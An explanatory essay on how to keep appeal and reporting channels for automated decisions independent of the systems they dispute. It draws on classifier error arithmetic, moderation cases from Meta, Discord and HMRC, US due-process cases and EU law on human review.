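# Keeping Appeal and Reporting Channels Independent of the Automated Systems They Challenge

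## How automated decisions go wrong and how people dispute them

Companies and public agencies use software to make many decisions about people. A social network removes a post, an AI company closes an account, or a tax office suspends a benefit, often before an employee has looked at the case. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the people affected need a way to dispute them. They may fill in a form, write to customer support, or go to a regulator or a journalist. A channel is the whole route such a complaint takes, from where someone lodges it to the point where a ruling takes effect.

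Lawyers have long asked how independent an appeal or reporting channel should be from the officials and judges whose decisions are in dispute, who owe a hearing to the people those decisions affect. The question takes a new form with software, because one program can make millions of decisions a day and will usually make the same mistake when it receives the same input.

### Scores and thresholds

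Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as allowed and forbidden. A classifier usually computes a score for each input, often an estimate of the probability that the input breaks a rule, and compares it with a fixed threshold. The system blocks, removes or bans when the score is above the threshold. An error is called a false positive when a permitted act or person scores above the threshold, and a false negative, or miss, when a violation scores below it.

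The score comes from data, but somebody has to choose the threshold. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) writes the rule as "decide 1 if $p(x) > \tau$, otherwise 0", where $p(x)$ is the probability that a person with the recorded features $x$ has some property (will default on a loan, has cheated in an exam) and $\tau$ is the threshold. Whoever sets $\tau$ accepts in advance that some people will get a wrong decision, and the paper treats setting it as an ethical choice. A school that fails every student whose probability of cheating exceeds 90% knows that some of the students just above the threshold did not cheat.

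Changing the score threshold at which a classifier flags people reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a constructed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, with the scores unchanged, cuts the share of true cases missed from 52.6% to 26.6% but raises the share of innocent people flagged from 9.3% to 26.9%.

In early 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its moderation to reduce mistaken removals. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it raised thresholds, added layers of review for some removals, and shut down the automated systems that made the most mistakes. Mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same months, the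 prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. The figures show a tradeoff, but its exact size is unclear because Meta changed several things at once.

An operator can also build a better classifier, which can reduce one kind of error without the full corresponding increase in the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a case. The AI company deliberately launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A classifier sent those questions to a less capable model, including some that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's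 rules and retraining it, Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests and checked that harmful requests still generally triggered the block. Someone who asked about a lab result at launch and got the weaker model had therefore encountered a deliberate policy rather than a bug.

### A million accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its classifier flags 95% of the accounts that break the rules and 0.5% of those that don't.

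| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Keep the rules | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,945 flagged accounts, 4,995 are innocent, or about 84%. The classifier is rarely wrong about any given innocent account, but innocent accounts outnumber the others by 999 to 1, and a small fraction of a huge group swamps a large fraction of a tiny one. In general, if a share $p$ of accounts breaks the rules, the classifier catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

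$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + t\,p}.$$

If 100,000 of the million accounts broke the rules, the same classifier would correctly flag 95,000 accounts and wrongly flag 4,500, so fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If only 1,000 broke the rules, raising the threshold would have limited benefit. If it lowered the false positive rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%, the platform would flag 800 rule-breakers and 999 innocent accounts. More than half of the flags would still be wrong, and 200 rule-breakers would escape instead of 50.

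An operator can also describe the same mistakes with two very different numbers. In the example, "We wrongly flag 0.5% of innocent accounts" and "84% of the accounts we flag are innocent" are both true. Meta publishes both kinds of figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Both are far better than the 16% in the example, but the Facebook figure still means that roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed items, and its *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these people also make mistakes.

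The classifier produces those 4,995 errors on an ordinary day, when everything works. Other errors come from faults around the classifier. The chat platform Discord matches uploaded images against known harmful material, and in 2026 the matching flagged grids, spreadsheets and chessboards. Staff reviewed the images and cleared them. But a bug had turned what should have been a temporary pause on uploads into a ban and also stopped the ban from lifting, according to the company's statement as quoted by GMX (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) puts the number of wrongly banned accounts at more than 8,000. Discord later restored them.

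Bad data can do as much damage as bad code, even in a system with no trained model. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a wide rollout of a scheme that suspended child benefit for parents who appeared to be abroad according to Home Office travel data. The data recorded intended trips, so a cancelled flight could count as a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through Ireland appeared never to have returned. In a pilot, staff first checked payroll records for a current British job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check from the start of the process when it had to use temporary staff. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were ineligible claimants, while 59% were either eligible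 or removed by later payroll checks. HMRC thinks the ineligible share was lower than the pilot's 54% because it had let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 59% may have been cleared only because the test was less strict.

### Reports, appeals, escalation and recourse

People who run into such a decision can do several things about it, and the differences matter for the design of a channel.

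An error report is a message that a system has gone wrong, and it need not ask for a new decision in the sender's own case. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that harmless strings of code can trigger the model's filters. It invites anyone whose request was wrongly blocked to tell the support team and says these reports help make the filter more accurate, but it does not promise a new decision on the request.

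In an appeal, the affected person asks for a new decision in their case. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user who thinks a ban is wrong logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, and a team can investigate why the account was disabled. OpenAI ties each appeal to one decision, so a user with separate notices about a suspension and another account action must follow the link for the decision they want to appeal.

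Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority, inside or outside the organisation. The child benefit errors were escalated outside HMRC when the National Audit Office opened an inquiry after articles in The Detail and the Guardian, as reported in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports an apology from HMRC's most senior official and criticism from the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee. Publicity can also escalate one person's case, as in Sharma's (2026) *A Google account ban just went viral*, which reports Google's admission that it had suspended a developer by mistake.

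An organisation can handle error reports well but appeals badly, or the reverse. For example, it can retrain a filter after an error report but leave the sender banned, or grant an appeal without changing the filter.

All three contest something as wrong. In recourse, the person accepts the decision and changes their situation to get a better one next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as looking forward and contestation as looking back. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have won an interview, and then looks for one, is using recourse. The paper's imagined mortgage applicant, Aisha, needs contestation. Her bank's system turns her down because her ratio of debt to income is too high, but the ratio is wrong because of a clerical error or an outdated record. Advice to pay off debts would be useless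 to her. Anthropic's help page for blocked developers offers both routes, since it also suggests rephrasing the request or switching to an older model. That may be the quickest way to get work done, but it leaves a person who did nothing wrong to work around the filter's mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a decision is wrong. The first is that the data about the person are false and correct data would reverse the result, as in Aisha's case. The second is evidence that the system never considered, such as the drafts and version history of a student accused of cheating. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers can usually train many models that fit the same data about equally well but disagree about a particular person. If 70 of 100 such models would flag her and 30 would clear her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is right.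 A company that in effect picked one of the 100 at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

Few complainants can prove their case at the outset, so Huang and Grote set a lower standard of evidence for triggering a review than for overturning a decision. They require only a serious possibility of error to trigger a review.

### When the complaint runs through the disputed system

If all 4,995 innocent account holders appeal and the platform reruns the same classifier on the same data, it will flag all of them again. Each gets a second refusal that looks like confirmation of the first. The platform's records show thousands of appeals and no reversals, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the classifier is accurate. An appeal channel that relies on the disputed system can therefore both repeat an error and hide it. This kind of false positive is discovered only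 when something new enters the case, such as a fact missing from the original data or a reviewer who tends to make different errors.

The child benefit anti-fraud scheme shows how checking a different record can correct automated decisions. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the point of departure. Rechecking the same booking data would again have shown families as abroad when they had never flown. HMRC restored many payments by bringing back a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November 2025 about 40% of eligible claimants had been reinstated automatically.

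Some operators rely on automation for both the original decision and the appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who wrongly lose a Facebook or Instagram account can often appeal only through more AI. Whether that is as bad as the rerun described above depends on how similar the two systems are.

A reviewer is also only one part of the route. Discord had human reviewers, and they reached the right answer, and the bans stayed. Insulation, the degree to which a channel works without the system it challenges, can therefore differ from one part of the same channel to the next, and five questions test it:

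1. Access: can the person reach the channel?
2. Intake: does the complaint get through to someone who can deal with it?
3. Evidence: who holds the record of what happened?
4. Decision: who decides?
5. Force: does the ruling take effect?

Keeping appeal and reporting channels separate from automated systems takes labour and creates a security risk. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates that screening air passengers in the European Union at a false-positive rate the public would accept, 12.7%, would take about 140,000 manual checks a day. The security risk arises because any way around a classifier is open to the 950 rule-breakers as well as the 4,995 innocent account holders, and attackers will look for one.

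## The case for a reviewer outside the system

Anyone who asks a company or an agency for separation, despite its cost and risk, needs a good argument. The usual one comes from due process, the body of law on how a government must treat people before it takes something away from them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision that seriously harms a person requires a hearing.
2. A hearing counts only if the hearer could decide otherwise.
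3. A system that re-runs its own judgment cannot decide otherwise.
4. So the reviewer must stand outside the system.

Lawyers worked out most of this argument before automated decisions existed. Only the claim about re-running is newer. The argument supports a weaker conclusion than its supporters tend to want.

### A hearing before the harm

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments on a caseworker's recommendation if a supervisor agreed. The family then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and anything they added in writing. They could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a family that wins months later has gone without "the very means by which to live" in the meantime. State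 rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but officials conceded that they did not meet those deadlines.

There are two reasons to hold a hearing: accuracy, since people know things about their own cases that the file lacks, and respect for the person. *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State* (2018) derives the duty to hold one from a social contract under which a government owes its citizens dignity, and therefore a full and fair chance to answer an accusation. Better original decisions weaken the case from accuracy but not the case from respect, and much of the dispute over automated appeals is about how strong a reason respect is.

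Even less severe harms can justify human review. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, points to *Goss v. Lopez*, where the Supreme Court held that pupils facing a suspension of ten days or less must be told the charge and given a chance to tell their side. He would require a human decision, an explanation and an appeal in all but the most trivial or routine cases.

These rulings bind governments. A chat platform that closes an account does not violate the American Constitution, however carelessly it acts. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and covering private companies as well. Until a legislature does that, the first premise is a moral claim when someone makes it against an American platform. (European law already contains duties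 of human review.)

### A hearer who can change the result

The second premise draws on the old maxim that no one may judge their own case. The Supreme Court relied on it in *In re Murchison* (1955), when it threw out two witnesses' contempt convictions because the Michigan judge who tried them had also questioned them in secret and charged them. *Goldberg* cites that case when it calls an impartial decision-maker essential. *Some Kind of Hearing* (Friendly, 1975) lists what a fair hearing might contain, and lawyers still use the list. The version that Ballotpedia reproduces puts an unbiased tribunal first, ahead of notice, evidence, witnesses and lawyers.

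In *Goldberg*, the Court required only limited separation between the original decision-maker and the reviewer. A welfare official who already knew something of the case could still review it, as long as that official had taken no part in the original decision, so a colleague from the same department would do. The Court was stricter about who speaks for the family. It rejected New York's practice of having the caseworker relay the family's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts behind the charge. A platform that has the disputed classifier summarise a user's appeal for the reviewer has the same problem.

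The reviewer also needs the power to change the decision. Pasquale cites *Morgan v. United States* for the rule that whoever hears a case must be the one who decides it. A support agent who can read complaints about a ban but can't lift it doesn't meet that standard.

"Could decide otherwise" needs some tightening. A coin toss could come out differently the second time, and nobody would call it a hearing. The point matters in practice because many AI models choose their answers partly at random, so the same model may flag a post at noon and pass it five minutes later. The result has to be able to change because of what the person says. Write $x$ for the file, $f(x)$ for the original decision, $e$ for whatever the person adds, and $r(x,e)$ for the result of the review. If the original decision was wrong, a real hearing needs some truthful $e$ for which

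$$r(x,e) \neq f(x).$$

If a review only re-runs the same fixed program, then $r(x,e) = f(x)$ for every $e$, so nothing the person writes can change the result.

### What a re-run can and cannot correct

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) put the third premise in a legal context. In Pasquale's summary, Citron warned that American states were deciding benefit claims with code that oversimplified the law. If a programmer encodes a rule incorrectly, the program gives the wrong answer to every claimant the rule affects, and gives it again to any claimant who asks the program to reconsider. Pasquale also describes a Michigan system called MIDAS, which accused more than 40,000 people of claiming benefits they weren't owed and billed them about five times the original sum. About 93% of the charges were false.

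In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) ask that any government system be able to reproduce a past decision exactly, because nobody can examine a decision that comes out differently each time. But re-running such a system on the same case only repeats the original decision, so a re-run is useless as an appeal.

The premise has an exception, though, when the error is in the record. Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision goes wrong: developers trained the system on bad data, the code misstates the law, the record about the person is false or incomplete, an official misreads the output, or the tool works as designed but still errs in some percentage of cases. If the record is false, the same program can correct the decision once it has the right information. Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had her debt ratio wrong, needs someone to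 enter the correct number, which has to come from outside the system, and run the program again.

Correcting a figure won't fix any of the other errors. When a program flags a student's honest essay because it resembles machine writing, no figure is wrong. The student needs a reviewer who will weigh something the program ignores.

### Outside of what?

The argument runs together two worries that have different cures.

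The maxim against judging one's own case is meant to prevent self-interested decisions. The Michigan judge had made an accusation and had a reason to want it upheld. With automated systems, the maxim applies to the company, which pays for every review, may have to explain its mistakes and may prefer to refuse appeals quickly. It doesn't apply directly to the classifier, which has no stake in whether its decision is reversed.

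The other worry is repetition, which belongs to the program and would remain even if the company were perfectly disinterested.

A company that builds a second, different classifier for appeals may repeat fewer of the original mistakes, depending on how many errors the two classifiers share, but it still has an interest in the outcome. An independent body that decides appeals by consulting the original score has no such interest but still repeats the mistakes. The review must therefore bring in something that the first decision lacked, and whoever runs the review should not be better off for ignoring it. These premises do not support the broader conclusion that a human or another organisation must conduct the review. *Goldberg* suggests that courts will tolerate a fair amount of institutional interest as long as a different official decides.

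Legislators have also found ways to protect people that depend less on who the reviewer is. Kaminski and Urban sort procedures for contesting a decision along two axes. One runs from rules, which fix exact steps and deadlines, to standards, which leave room for judgment. The other runs from laws that mainly provide a procedure to laws that also give the person a substantive right, meaning a right to a certain result if the facts are as they say. The four laws that they examine fit the scheme roughly like this:

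| | Mainly procedure | Substantive right as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | US copyright takedown law | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Standards | Right to contest under the EU's data protection regulation | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under the takedown law, a website removes a video when someone alleges copyright infringement. If the uploader sends a formal objection, the website must restore the video within about two weeks unless the accuser goes to court, so the website never has to judge who is right. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge complains to the card company, which investigates its own bill. The cardholder may withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, and the company must correct the error or explain itself within 90 days. Although this arrangement seems to breach the maxim, the fixed deadline and the right to withhold payment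 provide some of the protection that an outside reviewer would.

A standard leaves much more to the reviewer's good faith than a rule does. When a person asks a search engine to remove an embarrassing result, the company weighs that person's privacy against the public's interest in knowing. Independence matters more in such decisions because no one can verify them against a checklist.

### What a safeguard is worth

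Even people who accept all this may think a review is not worth its cost. American courts have a method for deciding that question. George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In the early 1970s the agency wrote that he had recovered enough to work. He disagreed by letter, but the agency stopped his payments. He could still get a hearing before an administrative judge, but the whole process took more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to that hearing before the payments ended.

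The Court weighed what the person stands to lose, how many errors the extra safeguard would prevent, and what it would cost the government. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, so the Court expected the typical loss to be smaller than in *Goldberg*. The decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports, so an oral hearing seemed likely to correct fewer errors than it would in welfare cases. The Court also reasoned that money for hearings might come out of the budget for deserving claimants. It cited Friendly for this point, though his own list of the elements of a fair hearing begins with an unbiased tribunal. Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge had lost his house to foreclosure and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

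Companies overread *Mathews* when they cite it to justify having no independent review at all. Eldridge lost only his claim to a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. He kept his right to a later hearing before a judge, then to review by a court, and to full back pay if he won. The Supreme Court has used the *Mathews* balance to decide how formal a hearing must be, but not to excuse a biased adjudicator.

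The Court named factors and gave no formula, but a simple one makes the balance easier to see. Let $q$ be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, $s$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $L$ the loss from one wrong decision. Let $c$ be the cost of a review, $w$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, and $H$ the harm from one such reversal. The review is worth its cost when

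$$q\,s\,L > c + (1-q)\,w\,H.$$

Suppose an automated system hides a comment and closes an account that holds ten years of messages and a small business's customers. In this example, where all the figures are invented, 30% of the appealed decisions are wrong. A human reviewer corrects 80% of those and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones.

| | Hidden comment | Closed account |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong decision ($L$) | $0.50 | $1,000 |
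| Cost of a human review ($c$) | $2 | $20 |
| Harm from a wrong reversal ($H$) | $1 | $500 |
| Expected benefit per appeal | $0.12 | $240 |
| Expected cost per appeal | $2.04 | $37.50 |

Human review of the account is clearly worthwhile, and would remain so unless fewer than about one in eighteen appealed closures were wrong. Human review of the comment is not worthwhile even if every appealed decision is wrong, because the expected benefit would be only 40 cents. A different classifier that costs a cent per appeal and corrects 40% of the errors would be worthwhile for the comment, with a benefit of 6 cents, provided it made few wrong reversals of its own. A bare re-run isn't worth even a fraction of a cent in either case, because its $s$ is zero and it prevents no errors.

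The weak point of the method is $q$. In *Mathews* the two sides proposed reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6% for the same programme, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court gave the figures little weight. The method also averages the loss across cases. The Court wrote that due process rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which does little to help a candidate whose comment is removed just before an election.

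### Would a better machine do?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better. If a system's scores are well calibrated, 95% of the accounts that score 0.95 really do break the rules. Decisions by human judges and officials aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. People tire, disagree with one another and hold prejudices, and nobody can inspect their reasoning either.

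The invented reviewer from the last example corrects 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 5% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer corrects 240 and wrongly reverses 35, which reduces the errors from 300 to 95. If the company then improves its classifier until only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 16 but wrongly reverses 49, which raises the errors from 20 to 53. Counting both kinds of error equally, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove when fewer than about 6% of appealed decisions are wrong, and more systems will fall below that rate as classifiers improve.

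So a human reviewer is not automatically an improvement, and anyone who wants to require one needs another reason. But calibration describes groups. If a perfectly calibrated system scores 1,000 accounts at 0.95 and all of them are closed, fifty of the owners did nothing wrong, even though the decisions were well calibrated. A better score can't help them, because the system has already used all the information it has. One of them might have a purchase receipt, or an explanation of what a slang word means in her town. A machine gives her a hearing, in the sense of the second premise, if it can read the receipt and change the result, but not if it only reports 0.95 again. Huq's objection defeats the claim that the reviewer must be human, but not the three premises or the narrower conclusion that a review must bring in something new.

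The best reply on behalf of humans is that the procedure can matter apart from its accuracy. Pasquale imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a machine-learning program end their benefits, with no appeal. If the program were exactly as accurate as the officials it replaced, and accuracy were all that mattered, the claimants would be $20 a month better off. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce the bargain, and anyone who agrees with Pasquale must value something in the procedure itself.

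Pasquale draws on the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who argue for role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy those who judge should be open to judgment in turn. Unlike a program, an official who takes away someone's income knows what losing an income would mean and could one day face the same kind of decision. They hold that role-reversibility has value even if it never improves a decision.

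Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people care whether an authority has the right to decide, as well as whether it decides accurately. They are more willing to accept even an unwelcome decision when someone gives them reasons they can follow and a credible review. This argument is limited because Abiri uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, as a belief people hold, and a pleasant but empty appeals process might produce that belief too. The requirement that whoever hears the appeal be able to reach a different decision rules out such a process, regardless of how people feel about it.

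These replies strengthen the first premise because they explain why a person deserves a hearing even from a very accurate system. They support the case for a human reviewer less than their proponents hope. A contractor who spends twenty seconds on an appeal and sends a form letter shows little respect to anyone. A program that names the rule, quotes the offending sentence and answers the person's objection gives reasons, though not fellow feeling. Role-reversibility is the only argument here that requires a human being, and it is most convincing for decisions about prison, benefits or child custody. It may extend to an account on which someone's livelihood depends, but it demands too much when applied to a hidden comment.

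A hearing shows respect to everyone who appeals, including those who are rightly refused, so that respect adds a fixed amount to the benefit of each review. With the invented figures, that amount would have to exceed $1.90 for human review of the comment to be worthwhile. Few people would pay that much to have a stranger read their complaint about a comment. A sentence giving the reason for the decision would cost almost nothing, and Abiri suggests publishing general principles in plain language where explaining each decision separately isn't feasible.

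### The appeals nobody files

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, challenges the argument on different grounds in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek argues that lawyers mistakenly treat moderation as a series of small trials and try to make each one fairer. But a platform makes millions of decisions a day, and the important choices are in the rules, classifiers, thresholds and staffing plans behind them. An individual appeal helps the person who files it but not the others affected by the same fault, and the people who file are likely to be those with the most time and confidence. *Goldberg* itself quotes a remark that pursuing an appeal takes a security and tenacity that "few dependent people have".

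The Discord fault of 2026, in which bans stayed in place after staff had cleared the images, is a good test case because much of it is on record. Discord said in a statement quoted by GMX that the bug hit about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and about 200 more over the following weekend. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, mentions one user who claimed that Discord had permanently suspended the account for child sexual abuse material over a screenshot from the game Minecraft.

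Much of this supports Douek. One software fix and one mass restoration solved a problem that thousands of correct individual decisions by staff had not. If Discord had left the bug in place but run a perfect appeals service, and one user in ten had appealed, about 820 of the first 8,200 people would have got their accounts back and the other 7,380 would have stayed banned.

The company could also have found the fault without a single complaint, by comparing the accounts that staff had cleared with the accounts still banned. Any account in both groups was an error. This is the kind of check on the system that Douek wants, and it would have worked on the first day.

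But a system-wide view can miss things too. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) puts Discord's monthly users at more than 200 million, so the bug reached about one user in 24,000. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate of wrongful bans could easily have missed it. Discord took about two months to act, and no surge in bans prompted it. The bug banned about 100 people a day over the weekend that finally got the company's attention, compared with roughly 130 a day over the whole period if it began on 1 May, and more if it began later. The latest victims probably drew attention because they had something obvious in common. They had posted chessboards, inventories and other grids, and they compared notes and complained in public.

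Complaints from individuals therefore did help people who never complained. Landau and colleagues argue for a right to challenge decisions partly because challenges reveal systemic errors, and a high rate of them may be a sign that an agency should redesign or retire the system. Whether an appeal also helps other people depends on what the organisation does next. If one in ten of Discord's wrongly banned users had appealed, about 13 appeals a day would have arrived with the same contradiction in the file, an image that had been cleared and a ban that was still in force. A reviewer who could see those files and was allowed to question engineers could have ended the problem in the first week of May. Abiri calls for remedies of this sort, which correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

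Douek's objection doesn't refute any of the three premises. A person who loses an account still has a claim to a hearing, and a re-run still doesn't provide one. The objection does refute the assumption that an outside reviewer is enough, or is always the best use of the money. For hidden comments, the invented figures strongly support the systems view. If one bad rule hides 500,000 harmless comments, the loss at 50 cents each is $250,000, and a company could have people check a sample of 5,000 for $10,000. No sensible number of individual appeals would do as well. Douek still supports separation, and proposes that companies separate the staff who enforce the rules from the staff responsible for growth or political relations. This addresses the company's interest in the outcome at the level where that interest does the most damage.

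The Discord case also shows that the second premise requires more than it first appears to. Staff could disagree with the software, but for two months their conclusions didn't open anyone's account. If deciding includes making the decision take effect, as the rule in *Morgan* implies, these users never had a hearer who could decide otherwise. They hadn't had a hearing either, because staff checked their images but didn't listen to them.

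The mass repair may not have reached everyone. Discord said it had restored every affected account, but Windows Central reports that a note other users added to the company's post on X disputes this. Anyone the repair missed had to complain individually again, and Discord advised them to reply to the post.

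## What the law means by human review

As the Discord case shows, a legal duty to involve a person achieves little until someone defines what that person must do. European laws on automated decisions use several phrases for human involvement that carry different requirements.

A decision is solely automated when no person has real influence on the result. Human intervention means a person takes up one individual's case, usually because that individual asked. Supervision by qualified staff means people with suitable skills are responsible for how a process runs, whether or not they look at every case.

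A platform could arrange account closures and appeals in at least four ways:

| Who decides closures | Who decides appeals | Is the closure solely automated? | Does a person reconsider the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | A program, while experts check a monthly sample | Yes | No |
| An employee who approves whatever a program proposes | A program | Yes, because the approval changes nothing | No |
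| A program | A trained employee | Yes | Yes |
| A trained employee who studies each file | A program | No | No |

Qualified staff clearly supervise appeals when a trained employee decides them, but lawyers disagree about whether checking a monthly sample is enough. If an employee carefully studied a user's file before the account was closed, the closure was not solely automated, so the GDPR gives that user no right to have another person review it.

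### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. Closing an account that someone uses to earn a living would probably count, but hiding a comment probably wouldn't.

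Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least "human intervention on the part of the controller", a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, so a bank that refuses a loan also supplies the person who reconsiders the refusal. Article 22(3) does not apply when a law authorises the decision. That law must contain its own suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify.

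An organisation can't escape these rules by having someone click "approve". Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines set the same standard for a reviewer under Article 22(3), who must also consider whatever the affected person adds. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone.

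Article 22 covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, so a company could comply by assigning all its good reviewers to work on cases before a decision is made and none to review decisions afterward. Careful reviewers also make mistakes, and without later review those mistakes might go uncorrected.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its draft turned the right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. National governments resisted too. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the governments' first compromise text appeared by March to have dropped the change to the article's structure.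 The second compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's April note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but relaxed the exception for contracts, so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

In lending, for example, such a change would let a bank automate loan decisions even if it had enough staff to assess every application. More applicants would then get an automated refusal, and the right to human intervention afterwards would become their main protection.

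In June, a joint committee draft in the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). EU governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains the law.

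### Does every complaint need a person?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms in the EU, applies its human review duty to complaints, whether a person or a program made the first decision. This means it also covers mistakes made by employees. Under Article 20 (Council of the EU, 2022), users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes or hides what they posted, stops them earning money from it, or closes their account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

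Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20. An AI company's private chat service is probably outside it too, because the article applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that spread their users' content to the public.

Article 20(6) of the DSA puts decisions on complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and it forbids platforms to leave those decisions entirely to software. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman say they think this requires people to supervise the complaint system as a whole. They reject the reading that everyone who complains gets a human reviewer, and think platforms should reserve personal review for the gravest measures.

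Their textual argument rests on Recital 58, a passage in the DSA's preamble that calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". The grammatical subject is the systems, not the complaints. The word "supervision" in Article 20(6) also suggests oversight above the level of the individual case. The EU's Copyright Directive of 2019 lends their reading some support, though Griffin and Stallman do not mention it. Its Article 17(9) requires human review of "decisions to disable access to or remove uploaded content", so EU legislators already had wording that applied review to decisions when they applied it to systems in the DSA three years later.

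But the wording of Article 20(6) counts against the systemic reading. It applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 is about the reasoned answer that each complainant receives. If a program writes that answer without human involvement, the platform has decided the complaint solely by automated means, however well its experts supervise the program. On the systemic reading, the ban on solely automated decisions would add almost nothing to the duty of supervision. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't override one. Recital 58 also fits either reading, since a system in which people review the complaints is itself subject to human review.

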